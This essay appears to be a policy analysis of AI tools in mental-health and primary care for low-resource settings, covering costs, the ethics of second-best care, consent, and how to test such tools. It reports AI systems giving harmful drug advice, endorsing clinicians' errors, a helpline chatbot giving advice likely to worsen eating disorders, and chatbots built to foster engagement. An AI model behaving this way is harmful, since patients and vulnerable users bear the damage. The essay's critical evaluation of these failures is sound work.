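Using AI as an assistant is safer only if the person it assists notices its mistakes, and a study in Kenya suggests that people often don't. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company. The clinicians, most of whom were not doctors, could click a button to get GPT-4o's advice on a patient. The clinics provided general primary care, and only 5% of the patients had neurological or psychiatric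 problems.

Kenyan doctors who reviewed the records found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 consultations (7.8%). The most common problems were unsuitable drugs and failure to consider an important diagnosis. In 67 of the 115, the AI's harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes, so clinicians stopped it only 42% of the time.

Good advice had less influence. The clinician's original notes raised a safety concern in 547 consultations, and the AI's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of them (22%). In 362 cases, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan even though the AI had given them helpful guidance.

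There are reasons to be cautious about this contrast. Many of the most serious cases were judgment calls, and often the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician could "follow" its advice by changing nothing. The advice also reduced more risks than it introduced, and follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. But when the AI endorses a mistake, the clinician may become more confident in it, which is another way human review can fail.

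Evidence on later use of the tool is more encouraging about its advice, but not about how clinicians respond to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote most of that study.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomized trial with 9,691 patients. The AI improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans for about four cents per patient, and independent reviewers found no sign that it caused harm. But treatment failed for about 2% of patients with or without the AI. Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, but considered the clinician's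 response unjustified in 72% of cases.

A peer with 18 hours of training would probably find it even harder to tell good advice from bad. The Rawalpindi app avoids this problem because its scripts are fixed. Programs that use generative AI could start by using it to run practice conversations and choose recordings for review, where a mistake is less likely to reach a patient. An AI that tells a counselor during a session whether someone is suicidal needs to be tested as thoroughly as one that talks to patients directly.

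### What it costs to treat 1,000 women

In Rawalpindi, treatment cost $69 per woman with peers and the app, and $59 with health workers. Rahman and colleagues project that in a full-scale program these costs would fall to $24 with peers and the app and $44 with health workers, mainly because each tablet and training course would serve more women. The table uses those projections and includes the results for Mindsurf, the app tested in Mexico.

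| Option | Cost per 1,000 women (US$) | Counselors needed for a year | Likely benefit over no added treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf for six months | 6,000 | None | About 120 fewer with at least moderate depression |
| Health workers, standard program | 44,000 | 15 | About 300 more remissions, based on the original trial |
| Peers with the app | 24,000 | 25 | Not measured, but probably similar to health workers |

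On these figures, Mindsurf costs $50 for each woman who no longer has at least moderate depression, and the peers cost $80 for each additional remission. If the peers' benefit were closer to the average for lay counseling, about 15 more remissions per hundred people, each additional remission would cost $160. The stand-alone app therefore seems to do more good per dollar, but counselors seem to help more of the women they treat. Neither conclusion is certain, because the two trials took place in different countries and measured different outcomes.

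The table also assumes that every woman is online. Where many are not, Mindsurf's benefit would shrink, but peers could still visit everyone.

The projected cost of using peers may be too low. Peers received $2.44 per visit, so eight visits cost almost $20, which leaves less than $5 per woman for tablets, training and supervision. A peer who treated 40 women in a year would earn about $780 from visits, and it is unclear how many would stay for that. The projection also leaves out the $148,000 spent on designing the app. If using peers instead of health workers saves $20 per woman, a program would have to treat about 7,400 women to recover that amount.

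### When there is no one to hire

Supporters of stand-alone AI tools can reply that some places have no counselors to assist. Rahman and colleagues say peers need an organization to manage them, a professional to supervise them, a clinic that accepts referrals and reliable pay. They think the model could suit humanitarian emergencies, but they tested it in a settled rural area with working health centers. A program may be unable to keep counselors where fighting forces people to move every few weeks.

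A lack of money can also rule out counselors. A government that spends four cents per person a year on mental health has $4,000 for a district of 100,000 people. If it spent all of that on peers, it could treat about 170 women at the projected cost. The same money would give about 670 women Mindsurf for six months. Without outside funding, either option would leave most people with depression untreated.

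But where specialists are scarce, other local people may be able to do the work. The Rawalpindi program found its 50 peers through village elders, schools, local councils and health workers, and none of them had mental health experience. In Madhya Pradesh, more than 500 health workers had completed their training but weren't treating anyone. Before a ministry makes an AI tool the only provider, it should find out whether local people would take the job and what it would cost to pay and supervise them. A stand-alone tool is easier to justify if the ministry has tried and failed to recruit counselors than if it never budgeted for them.

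## Is a weaker treatment acceptable when the alternative is none?

Suppose a ministry has looked for counselors and found none it can afford. It could still give people an AI tool, which would probably help each person less than a supervised counselor would. Supporters say a modest benefit is better than none. Critics reply that people in rich countries would not accept this reasoning for themselves. Doctors and ethicists have had much the same argument for decades, mostly about HIV drugs.

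### The argument for offering the tool

The case for yes has four premises:

1. Many people with depression get no treatment, and there won't soon be enough money to give all of them the best one.
2. The tool does these people more good than harm, compared with what would happen to them without it.
3. Offering the tool doesn't deprive anyone of better care, now or later.
4. People who can't get the best treatment gain nothing if someone withholds the second best.

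If all four are true, refusing to offer the tool leaves some people worse off and helps nobody.

Persad and Emanuel (2016) argue in *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* that, in medicine generally, it can be ethical to provide a less effective treatment when its lower price allows more people to be treated. Their main example is stavudine, an HIV drug that can cause nerve damage and other serious side effects. Tenofovir is safer, but a year of treatment with it cost about $150 at the time, compared with $60 for stavudine. A program with $9 million for drugs could therefore treat 60,000 people with tenofovir or 150,000 with stavudine, and Persad and Emanuel would choose stavudine.

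Persad and Emanuel appeal to three principles to defend using a cheaper, less effective drug. On utility, the best option is the one that produces the most health for the money, which is usually to treat people who have nothing. On equality, they point out that the gap between treated and untreated patients is much larger than the gap between patients on the cheap drug and patients in rich countries on a better one, which critics often cite against the cheap drug. Priority to the worst off also supports the cheap drug, since untreated patients are worse off than patients who already take a flawed one.

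Persad and Emanuel's argument doesn't cover an AI tool that nobody has shown to work. They defend treatments that are "effective, even if not the most effective", and doctors already knew that stavudine controlled the virus. They also accept that the more expensive treatment is sometimes better value, so the cheaper option won't always do the most good.

The examples in *The Case for Resource Sensitivity* (Persad and Emanuel, 2017) also differ from an unattended chatbot because a clinician provides the treatment. The paper describes a doctor who screens for cervical cancer with laboratory tests in Chicago. In Botswana, she uses a cheaper, less sophisticated test, applying acetic acid to make suspicious tissue visible, and can treat it without waiting for a laboratory. Stavudine also requires a prescriber, who can watch for side effects. When an AI tool is the sole provider, no clinician is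 there to notice if the cheaper treatment is failing.

### The dispute over HIV trials

In 1994, researchers found that a course of the drug AZT cut transmission of HIV from mother to baby by about two-thirds. Most poor countries couldn't afford it, so researchers began testing shorter courses, usually against a placebo. The trials took place in 16 countries and included more than 12,000 women with HIV (Landes, 2005, *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*). The women in the placebo groups received no AZT, although the researchers knew the full course worked.

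In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell (1997) compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated until 1972. Defenders of both said the participants would not have received treatment anyway. Angell replied that researchers owe people in a comparison group the best known treatment, whatever the local standard of care is. Otherwise, sponsors could use a country's poverty to justify research they could not carry out at home.

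Harold Varmus and David Satcher, whose agencies funded many of the trials, defended them in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that the full course was too expensive for the countries involved and unproven in their conditions, and that comparing a treatment those countries might be able to use with a placebo would show most clearly whether it worked. A trial in Thailand soon found that a short course halved transmission.

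Peter Lurie, who led the criticism with Sidney Wolfe, thought the trials should have tested whether a short course kept most of the benefit of the full one, rather than whether it was better than nothing (*Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, The University Record). Supporters also pointed out that local officials had approved the trials. Lurie answered in Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* (1997) that officials who had to choose between a placebo trial and no trial would naturally choose the trial. A health ministry can be in the same position if a company or donor offers it an AI tool or nothing. Accepting the tool shows that the ministry prefers it to nothing, but the donor could have offered to pay for counselors instead.

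Persad and Emanuel argue that the dispute over trials doesn't carry over to ordinary care, because researchers have special duties to the people they study and can exploit them. They are mostly right, since a ministry that offers an app isn't withholding therapists for an experiment, as researchers withheld AZT. But the distinction is less clear when a company learns from its users. Landes notes that short-course trials in poor countries prompted research on better treatment in rich ones. If a company uses conversations with people in Malawi to improve a product it sells in the United States, it owes them more than free use of the app, because they are contributing to research as well as receiving care.

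### Who made care scarce?

According to *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, the debate focused on trial methods and left out a larger problem, that people couldn't afford the effective treatments that already existed. The physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer spent his career on that problem. *The power of one* (Gupta and Koenig, 2022) recounts that he rejected the "socialization for scarcity" that leads people to expect worse care for the poor. He and his colleagues treated HIV in Haiti and drug-resistant tuberculosis in Peru and Russia.

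On this view, the lack of counselors results from spending choices, and a plan that accepts the lack as permanent helps make it permanent. In a passage quoted in *Health, human rights and mobilization of resources for health*, Farmer admits that it is easier to demand resources than to produce them. He thought recognizing health care as a right would help people press governments, foundations and businesses to pay. That article notes that advocates rarely explain how a violated right leads to a particular action.

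Persad and Emanuel reply that health matters more than equal access to any particular treatment. Global health funding had barely grown since 2010, and without more money, insisting on the best treatment leaves millions with none. Some activists hoped that refusing second-best drugs would force companies to cut the price of better ones. Persad and Emanuel object that patients may refuse a drug in protest, but nobody else may make that sacrifice for them.

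This bargaining strategy is even less promising for mental health care. A drug company can cut its price, but no company is overcharging for counselors. Refusing an AI tool could help only by shaming a government into hiring people, which may be hard if that government spends almost nothing on mental health.

Offering poor people a weaker treatment can be called a double standard for two reasons. One is that the policy rests on a false and insulting belief about them, such as the past claim by some people that African patients couldn't take HIV drugs on schedule. Saying that poor people don't need anyone to talk to would be a similar mistake. The other is that the policy offers different treatments because the same money would save more lives in one country than in another. Persad and Emanuel think this is fair, but they accept that the defense is weaker within a single country, because its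 citizens owe each other more. A government that hires psychologists for the capital and buys a chatbot for the villages therefore needs a stronger justification than a charity with a small budget.

Rich countries also use some mental health software with little human monitoring. Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, mention Rejoyn, a program for symptoms of depression, and several apps in Germany that clinicians prescribe and patients use largely by themselves. These patients have at least seen a clinician who judged the program suitable for them, and the programs follow a fixed protocol. Kabrel and colleagues want a clinician or care coordinator to remain responsible for anyone who uses an open-ended generative chatbot. A ministry that adopted the same rules for its villages would avoid accusations of a double standard,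 but it would need some clinicians.

Brown and Halpern (2021) argue that chatbots can't replace human interaction if the goal is more inclusive mental health care. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* warns that treating chatbots as substitutes for therapy could make simulated relationships a normal part of care. People whom society already ignores might then get software designed to sound as if someone were listening. That would be a real loss even if their symptoms improved, but it doesn't follow that they would be better off without the software. In the Mexican trial, Angelucci and colleagues found that women with access to the app felt about 0.2 SD less lonely.

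Farmer's approach doesn't require a psychiatrist in every village either. In *Challenging orthodoxies*, he describes paying community health workers as a way to realize people's rights. Both sides could therefore support lay counselors where a ministry can pay and supervise them. They disagree about what to do when a ministry can't do this, or says it can't.

### Is the alternative really nothing?

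People without a therapist often have someone else to turn to. In allAfrica's *AI Can Open Door to Mental Health Care* (2026), the Rwandan psychologist Jean-Pierre Ndagijimana describes layers of support in which AI can give information and point people toward services, friends and classmates can offer company, and professionals can assess and treat. He says families matter at every layer. He is very concerned about people using AI as a "destination, rather than the entry".

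Many people in distress first go to a pastor, an imam or a traditional healer. These helpers may know the family, share the person's explanation of the problem and be able to visit. Some give bad advice or delay treatment for psychosis. An AI tool could add to their help by suggesting that someone talk to a trusted pastor and see a nurse about hearing voices. It could also draw people away from these helpers, as may have happened with the Indian student who confided in ChatGPT. Before a ministry describes a district as having no care, it should ask people there where they go for help.

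Sometimes care exists but people avoid it. Ndagijimana says that Rwanda now has clinical psychologists and mental health nurses at health centers, but that fear of judgment keeps people away. A young man who doesn't want his neighbors to see him at the clinic may message a chatbot first. The tool should help him reach the nurse. If officials count him as having no alternative, they might buy more software instead of giving the clinic a private entrance.

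The ministry could also spend the money on counselors. Angelucci and colleagues compared the cost of their app with the cost of several programs in which people without specialist training deliver the treatment. The last column in the table shows the cost of improving one person's mental health by 0.1 SD for one month, which takes into account how long the benefit lasted.

| Program | Cost per person (US$) | Effect at last measurement | Cost of 0.1 SD for a month (US$) |
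|---|---|---|---|
| Mindsurf, Mexico | 6 | 0.24 SD at 6 months | 0.37 |
| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan, original trial | 10 | 0.18 SD at 7 years | 0.03 |
| Healthy Activity Program, India | 66 | 0.23 SD at 5 years | 0.44 |
| Group interpersonal therapy, Kenya | 36 | 0.74 SD at 3 months | 3.24 |
| Problem Management Plus, Kenya | 1,189 | None at 12 months | – |

On these figures, treatment by health workers costs the least per month of benefit, because women who had seen one in Pakistan were still doing better seven years later. The $10 figure may leave out training or supervision, since treatment by health workers cost $59 per woman in a more recent trial. But even at $59, a month of benefit would cost about 18 cents, half as much as with Mindsurf.

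The comparison is rough because the studies used different prices and nobody knows whether Mindsurf's benefit will last beyond six months. If it lasts for years, the app could do more good per dollar. Human care can also waste a lot of money, as the Kenyan program did when it cost $1,189 per person and had no lasting effect. Still, officials can't assume that the cheapest treatment per person does the most good per dollar.

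### Reaching 1,000 people or 100

The strongest argument for a tool is the number of people it can reach. Suppose a ministry offers an app to 1,000 people, and the share with at least moderate depression falls by 12 percentage points, as in Mexico. That would mean 120 fewer cases. If counselors could treat only 100 people but lowered the share by 36 points, as in Harare, there would be 36 fewer cases. The app would prevent more than three times as many cases, even though its average effect per person is a third as large.

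This comparison is much less reliable than it looks, because the two trials recruited different kinds of people and used different questionnaires and cutoffs. The app was tested against a waiting list, which is easier to beat than the enhanced usual care used in the counselors' trial. The counselors' result in Harare was also unusually good. If they had achieved only the average for such programs, about 15 additional recoveries per 100 people, counselors who treated 100 people would compare even less favorably with the app.

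The assumption about reach matters just as much. In the earlier example of a district with 27% of people online, the app would prevent only about 32 cases, slightly fewer than counselors would prevent by reaching 100 people.

Counting cases also treats every improvement across the cutoff as equal and ignores improvements that don't cross it. Someone who goes from a score of 11 to 9 counts as one fewer case, while someone who goes from 24 to 12 doesn't count at all. A ministry that gives priority to the worst off might value the second change far more. In this example, counselors would do more good only if each case they prevented mattered more than 3.3 times as much as one the app prevented. That is possible if the counselors treat the sickest people, but it isn't obvious.

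The app helped some severely depressed women too. The table converts the percentages from Angelucci and colleagues' follow-up surveys into numbers per 1,000 women.

| Depression score (0–24) | Women on the waiting list | Women with the app | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 372 | 495 | 123 more |
| 10–14 | 297 | 272 | 25 fewer |
| 15–19 | 230 | 158 | 72 fewer |
| 20–24 | 100 | 75 | 25 fewer |

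So the total of 120 doesn't come only from women who were barely ill. But 233 of every 1,000 women with the app still scored 15 or more, including 75 with severe depression, and they would have no further treatment available if the app were their only provider.

A ministry that can afford even one counselor could give everyone the app and also have the counselor treat most of the 233 people within a year.

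### Can a stopgap become permanent?

A tool that helps people now may still weaken the case for hiring counselors later. Marlink (2017), in *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, accepts that cheaper treatment is sometimes right but warns that it can get in the way of better treatment, because officials may become complacent once they have partly dealt with an emergency.

In medicine, weaker treatments have sometimes been replaced once better ones became affordable. In 1997, WHO recommended a cheap drug combination with serious side effects for bacterial meningitis in poor countries, and the safer drug ceftriaxone in rich ones. In 2005, after ceftriaxone had become a cheap generic, WHO recommended it for poor countries too. But counselors' pay is unlikely to fall the way drug prices do, and software keeps getting cheaper, so the financial case for replacing an AI tool with counselors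 could weaken every year.

Patients might stop looking for human care because the AI tool satisfies them, or governments might stop paying for human care because the tool is available. These two possibilities need different evidence.

The evidence on patients is fairly reassuring where therapists exist. Mexican women with access to the app were more likely to see a therapist. Kabrel and colleagues also describe a chatbot that collects information from people referring themselves for therapy. After its use, waits were shorter, fewer people dropped out and more recovered. National Elf Service's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* discusses a claim by Habicht and colleagues that such tools can reduce inequalities in who gets treatment. These results don't show that general chatbots have the same effects, because general chatbots are designed to keep people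 talking rather than to bring them into a clinic.

These findings don't show how an AI tool would affect public budgets. The Mexican researchers randomized individual women, and a ministry might cut its counseling budget even as more people asked for counselors. To measure that effect, researchers would have to track hiring and spending for several years in districts with and without a tool. Outside government, an eating disorder helpline fired its staff in favor of a chatbot, which then gave advice likely to make eating disorders worse, according to Visible Magazine. This one case shows that an organization may replace its staff with a chatbot, but not how often that happens.

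A health ministry could replace its counselors with an app too gradually for anyone to notice. Suppose it employs ten counselors and two leave every year. If it buys an app and stops hiring replacements, it will have no counselors after five years, without having fired anyone. With the average effect of lay counseling, ten counselors who each treat 204 people a year would produce roughly 300 additional recoveries annually. If the app prevents 120 cases per 1,000 users, it would need about 2,500 new users a year to make up for the lost counselors.

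If officials count everyone who downloads the app as treated, the treatment gap appears to close and the request for more counselors looks unnecessary. A ministry can guard against this by reporting app users separately from people who saw a provider, keeping the counseling budget on its own line, and setting a date by which it must either hire counselors or explain publicly why it hasn't. It could also use the app's results to argue for hiring, since a list of 233 people who still have high scores after using it is good evidence that a district needs a counselor.

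### Consent when there is no other option

A person with only one option can still give meaningful consent. A patient with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, but she can still agree to it. She needs to understand what the surgeon will do, and nobody may threaten or mislead her. Someone who has no access to a counselor can consent to using an AI tool under the same conditions.

A woman's consent to using an app doesn't settle whether the ministry acted fairly. Landes, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, argues that forces outside people's control often determine what they can choose. Angell makes a related point about research, arguing that consent doesn't protect participants enough because researchers know so much more than they do. A woman may reasonably accept an app, and the government may still have wronged her by spending nothing on counselors. Officials shouldn't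 cite high enrollment as proof that people prefer software.

People must also be able to refuse the app without being penalized. They aren't choosing freely if a clinic makes them try the app before they can see the nurse, or moves them to the back of the line for declining. This matters most for people who share a phone, can't read well, or have good reasons not to put their troubles in writing.

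Dependence is a different worry, because it can develop after someone has freely agreed. A person might talk to a chatbot every night, feel a little better each time and never deal with the debt or marriage that is making them ill. Ndagijimana suggests judging AI partly by whether it strengthens people's ties to others. The Mexican app did well by that standard, since users became less lonely and most stopped using it within months. That result may not apply to companion apps or general chatbots, which have no course of treatment to complete.

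A company's business model can push it to encourage dependence. Angelucci and colleagues point out that most of the benefit may come in the first weeks, while a subscription business needs people to keep paying. A ministry could instead pay a fixed price per person for a course of treatment, so the company would have no reason to keep people using the app after they had recovered. If the company closes or the ministry stops paying, people with no other care suddenly lose their only provider. The contract should require enough notice for people to save their safety plans and for staff to contact those at risk.

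### Must users know that no one is watching?

Users need to know whether a person is reading what they write, because it affects what they do in an emergency. A woman who has taken an overdose might type that into the chat and wait for help if she believes a nurse is reading, but she might wake her sister if she knows that no one is. A company that lets her believe a nurse is there puts her in danger, even if every reply from the chatbot is kind and accurate.

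Phrases such as "supervised by clinicians" don't make clear whether someone is on duty. Kabrel and colleagues say that a trained person should remain "in the loop", but explain that this doesn't require a therapist to monitor every conversation as it happens. Professionals can understand the phrase that way, but a frightened user probably won't. Reviewing some conversations later, as Mindsurf's maker does, helps improve the app but doesn't mean someone is on duty.

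There are reasons not to emphasize that users are alone with a machine. Some people choose a chatbot because they don't want another person to know about their problems, and others may feel abandoned by such a warning. Designers can respect both groups by keeping the notice short and truthful and including what help exists. For example, it might say that the tool is a computer program, that nobody sees messages as they arrive, that staff may read some of them later, and that the clinic opens at eight. The tool should play the notice aloud for people who can't read, and repeat it whenever someone mentions suicide or violence, because few people in a crisis will remember what they agreed to when they signed up.

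## How should a tool be tested before people depend on it?

Telling users that nobody reads their messages is honest, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe to use without anyone reading them. Existing trials don't show this either, so a ministry considering a tool as the only provider has to ask for new tests and should say in advance what result would be good enough.

### What the published frameworks require

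*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) compares the development of AI therapy with that of self-driving cars and describes three stages, using insomnia treatment as an example. Assistive software collects a patient's sleep diary before the therapist's session. Collaborative software drafts a new sleep schedule, which the therapist checks and adjusts. Autonomous software delivers the whole course of treatment without a therapist.

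Under one proposal, developers would first show that a tool does little or no harm, as in early drug trials, and then compare it with standard treatments. Mistakes would be judged with common sense, so missing a mention of suicide would be unacceptable, but getting the name of a patient's partner wrong would be tolerable. The tool should also stop and refer people elsewhere when it isn't helping.

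Under this plan, clinicians supervise the first conversations, and the patient's main relationship is still with a therapist while researchers gather evidence for giving the software more independence. A district without therapists can't do this alone. It could use results from a city hospital, but those wouldn't show how the tool handles the local language or whether anyone nearby answers an alert. Hiring remote clinicians for the testing period would be better.

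The same group later developed READI, a checklist of six criteria described in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024). The last column of the table suggests what each criterion would mean in a place without clinicians.

| Criterion | Requirement | Without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The tool helps prevent dangerous behavior, and its own replies are not extreme or inflammatory | Someone else has to be able to respond to danger |
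| Privacy | Health information stays confidential, and users can see their own | Protection has to cover shared phones |
| Equity | The tool works equally well for different groups and suits their cultures | Nobody is there to correct a misunderstanding |
| Engagement | People use it neither too little nor too much | Nobody notices when a person disappears or can't stop |
| Effectiveness | Symptoms and impairment fall, and well-being improves | The benefit has to justify using the tool with no next step |
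| Implementation | The tool is cost-effective and fits into clinical practice | There is no clinical practice to fit into |

In the policy brief's example, a depression chatbot has good suicide detection and data protection but still falls short, because there is no evidence that it is better than no treatment, and its high daily use suggests it may be too engaging. The brief doesn't say how large a benefit would be enough.

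In their November 2026 framework, *Governance-ready AI in mental health*, Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues are stricter about human involvement. They argue that generative AI may support care only with accountable human oversight and after independent tests of its safeguards. They also want tools to screen out unsuitable users and refer people in crisis for help. They call for long-term monitoring because some harms build up slowly. For example, someone might consult a chatbot before every decision for weeks and keep postponing a visit to their clinician, even though no single reply was harmful.

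Their remedy for that person is a clinician who asks about the chatbot and helps them return to human care. A tool used without a clinician would automatically fail this framework, so a ministry can't use it to find out whether such a tool is better than nothing. The framework also rests partly on psychoanalytic theory, and Balcombe and colleagues illustrate it with an unvalidated design.

Experts have not settled on one standard for testing these tools. A WHO collaborating center in Delft invited about 30 experts to an online meeting in January 2026. According to Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), the field still urgently needs agreement on how to measure whether these tools help or harm young people.

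### Compared with what?

A trial's comparison group determines what a good result means.

| Comparison group | What a good result would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | The tool is better than waiting | Some of the benefit comes from expecting to improve |
| Usual care | The tool adds to what people in the district already get | Usual care differs greatly between places |
| Self-help workbook or free chatbot | The tool is better than something cheaper | If neither group does better, both treatments may be useless |
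| Supervised lay counselors | The tool could stand in for human treatment | The result means little if the counselors did badly |

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, recommends testing generative chatbots against scripted ones and established low-intensity treatments as well as waiting lists. This would matter to a ministry with no counselors, since it could afford a workbook or a scripted program instead. It could test the tool by assigning people to the tool, the workbook or usual care. If a ministry already employs lay counselors or could pay for them, it should compare the tool with those counselors.

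*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that average GAD-7 anxiety scores in the Kai trial rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 both in group therapy and on the waiting list. Group therapy was a weak benchmark because it did no better than waiting. To avoid this problem, a trial comparing a tool with counselors should include a smaller third group that gets usual care now and treatment later. If about 820 people see counselors, a third group of about 120 gives a 90% chance of confirming that the counselors had their usual effect.

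### How much worse than a counselor?

A non-inferiority trial against counselors needs a margin, which is the largest acceptable shortfall. One way to set it is to start from the benefit of lay counseling and decide how much of it the tool has to keep. Karyotaki and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.32 SD, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.38. If the tool has to keep half of the average benefit, the margin is 0.16 SD. Scores at the end of their trials had an SD of 6.2 points on the PHQ-9, so the average benefit was about two points, and the tool could do up to about one point worse than counselors.

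Each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / margin² people. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a tool that falls short by the full margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a tool that is exactly as good as the counselors a 90% chance of passing. With a margin of 0.16, each group needs about 820 people. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

| Benefit the tool must keep | Margin (SD) | Margin (PHQ-9 points) | People per group |
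|---|---|---|---|
| Half, if counselors' benefit is 0.35 SD | 0.175 | 1.1 | 690 |
| Half, if it is 0.32 SD | 0.16 | 1.0 | 820 |
| Half, if it is 0.26 SD | 0.13 | 0.8 | 1,240 |
| Two-thirds, if it is 0.32 SD | 0.107 | 0.7 | 1,850 |
| Three-quarters, if it is 0.32 SD | 0.08 | 0.5 | 3,280 |

To pass, the trial has to rule out a true shortfall of 0.16 SD, so a measured shortfall just under 0.16 SD is not enough. With 820 people per group, the tool's measured result could be at most about 0.06 SD worse than the counselors' for it to pass. A tool that was truly 0.05 SD worse would pass only about 60% of the time.

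The margin also makes sense only if the new trial resembles the trials used to set it. Most of those recruited patients in clinics, with an average PHQ-9 score of 14.3, and measured the result two to six months later. If a new trial enrolled people with scores around 7, even good counselors would have little room to help, and a useless tool could look nearly as good. Dropouts and counselors who don't follow the treatment can also make the groups look alike, so a carelessly run trial is biased in the tool's favor.

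A trial of this size is feasible. If a fifth of participants drop out, each group needs about 1,025 people at the start, and five counselors could treat that many in a year. Recruiting could be harder. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that researchers testing Wysa in London screened 2,161 patients to randomize 76. At that rate, two groups of 1,025 would require screening more than 58,000 people. Advertising online, as the Mexican researchers did, would be faster but would leave out the people whom counselors can reach but the tool can't.

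### Is half the benefit enough?

Lay counseling produces about 15 extra recoveries per 100 people, so a tool that kept only half the benefit would produce seven or eight. If a ministry replaced counselors with that tool for 10,000 people, about 700 fewer would recover. That is a large loss where counselors are already working. The Rawalpindi trial of peers used a stricter margin, which required keeping at least two-thirds of the benefit.

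Where there are no counselors, the ministry would mainly need to know that the tool works better than usual care. It could also compare the tool with counselors to learn how much more they would help people.

The margin is how much worse than counselors the tool can do in a trial and still pass. The company shouldn't choose it, because a wide margin makes its product easier to approve. Counselors whose jobs are at stake would benefit from a narrow one. It would be better for the ministry to hear from both, then set the margin with people who have had depression and live where it would offer the tool. It would be clearer to ask them whether they would accept seven fewer recoveries per 100 patients in exchange for no waiting list than to ask about standard deviations. The ministry should publish the margin before the trial starts.

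Trials of later tools should also compare them with the counselors rather than with the first tool that passed. If each new tool has to keep only half the benefit of the previous one, the second could pass with a quarter of the counselors' benefit and the third with an eighth.

### What "no serious events" means

A trial needs far more people to rule out rare harm than to measure average benefit. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, and temporary distress in four of the 336 people assigned to the chatbot. But if the true risk of a serious event were 1 in 200, a group of that size would have none about 19% of the time.

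When none of n people has an event, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk per person at about 3/n. If that risk is p, the chance that all n people avoid the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A higher risk would probably have produced at least one event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. For 336 people, the limit is 3/336, or about 0.9%.

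| People followed with no serious event | Risk could still be as high as | Events among a million users at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | 1 in 112 | 8,900 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Researchers would therefore have to follow 30,000 users without a serious event to exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000. These limits also apply only to people like those in the trial and to the period when someone was checking for harm. The Kai researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. In their companion analysis, 213 of 329 chatbot users answered the questionnaire three months after treatment, so the limit for harm reported only at that point would be about 1.4%. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if 40 of the users had a history of suicide attempts, the limit for them would be 7.5%.

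Waiting for zero suicide attempts doesn't make sense, because some people with depression will attempt suicide under any treatment. The later Goa trial recorded seven attempts among 495 patients in three months. At that rate, 30,000 similar patients would make more than 400 attempts, and a report of none would mean that patients hadn't been asked about them.

Drug researchers have the same problem when they test for side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the risk would have been below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added comparison patients who didn't get it.

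A trial of an AI tool needs a comparison group. If 1.4% of patients normally attempt suicide within three months, the trial would need about 2,200 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it would need about 315,000 per group. No ministry will run a trial that large before launch, so ministries can learn about very rare harm only by monitoring users after launch.

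How carefully researchers look for harm matters as much as how many people are in the trial. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, researchers asked both groups about any health problem or major stress, whether or not it seemed related to the app, and reviewed the answers every week. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the comparison group reported at least one. A trial that records only complaints about the app would miss a user whose drinking got worse but who never connected it to the app.

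### Four stages of testing

Before a tool becomes anyone's only provider, it could go through four stages of testing, each with less human protection or more people at risk than the last. The stopping rules in the table are examples, and local clinicians should set the actual limits before each stage begins.

| Stage | Participants | Human backup | Reason to pause or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | AI models or actors playing local users | None needed | Any reply that helps with a suicide plan, or more missed emergencies than agreed |
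| Supervised pilot | 100 to 200 local people | Staff read every conversation the same day and answer alerts at once | An urgent alert that nobody answers within an hour |
| Randomized comparison | At least 820 per group | Staff answer alerts | Clearly more people getting worse with the tool than with the comparison |
| Withdrawal of backup | About 1,260 per group | Emergency rescue only | More rescues than agreed |

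Testing with simulated patients lets developers find dangerous replies before anyone in distress reads them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 30 characters, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with one of six aims, such as getting approval for something risky. An AI model played each character three times with each of nine chatbots, for up to ten turns, and a second AI model scored the replies. Concerning behavior generally increased as the conversations went on, so tests of single replies would have missed some of it.

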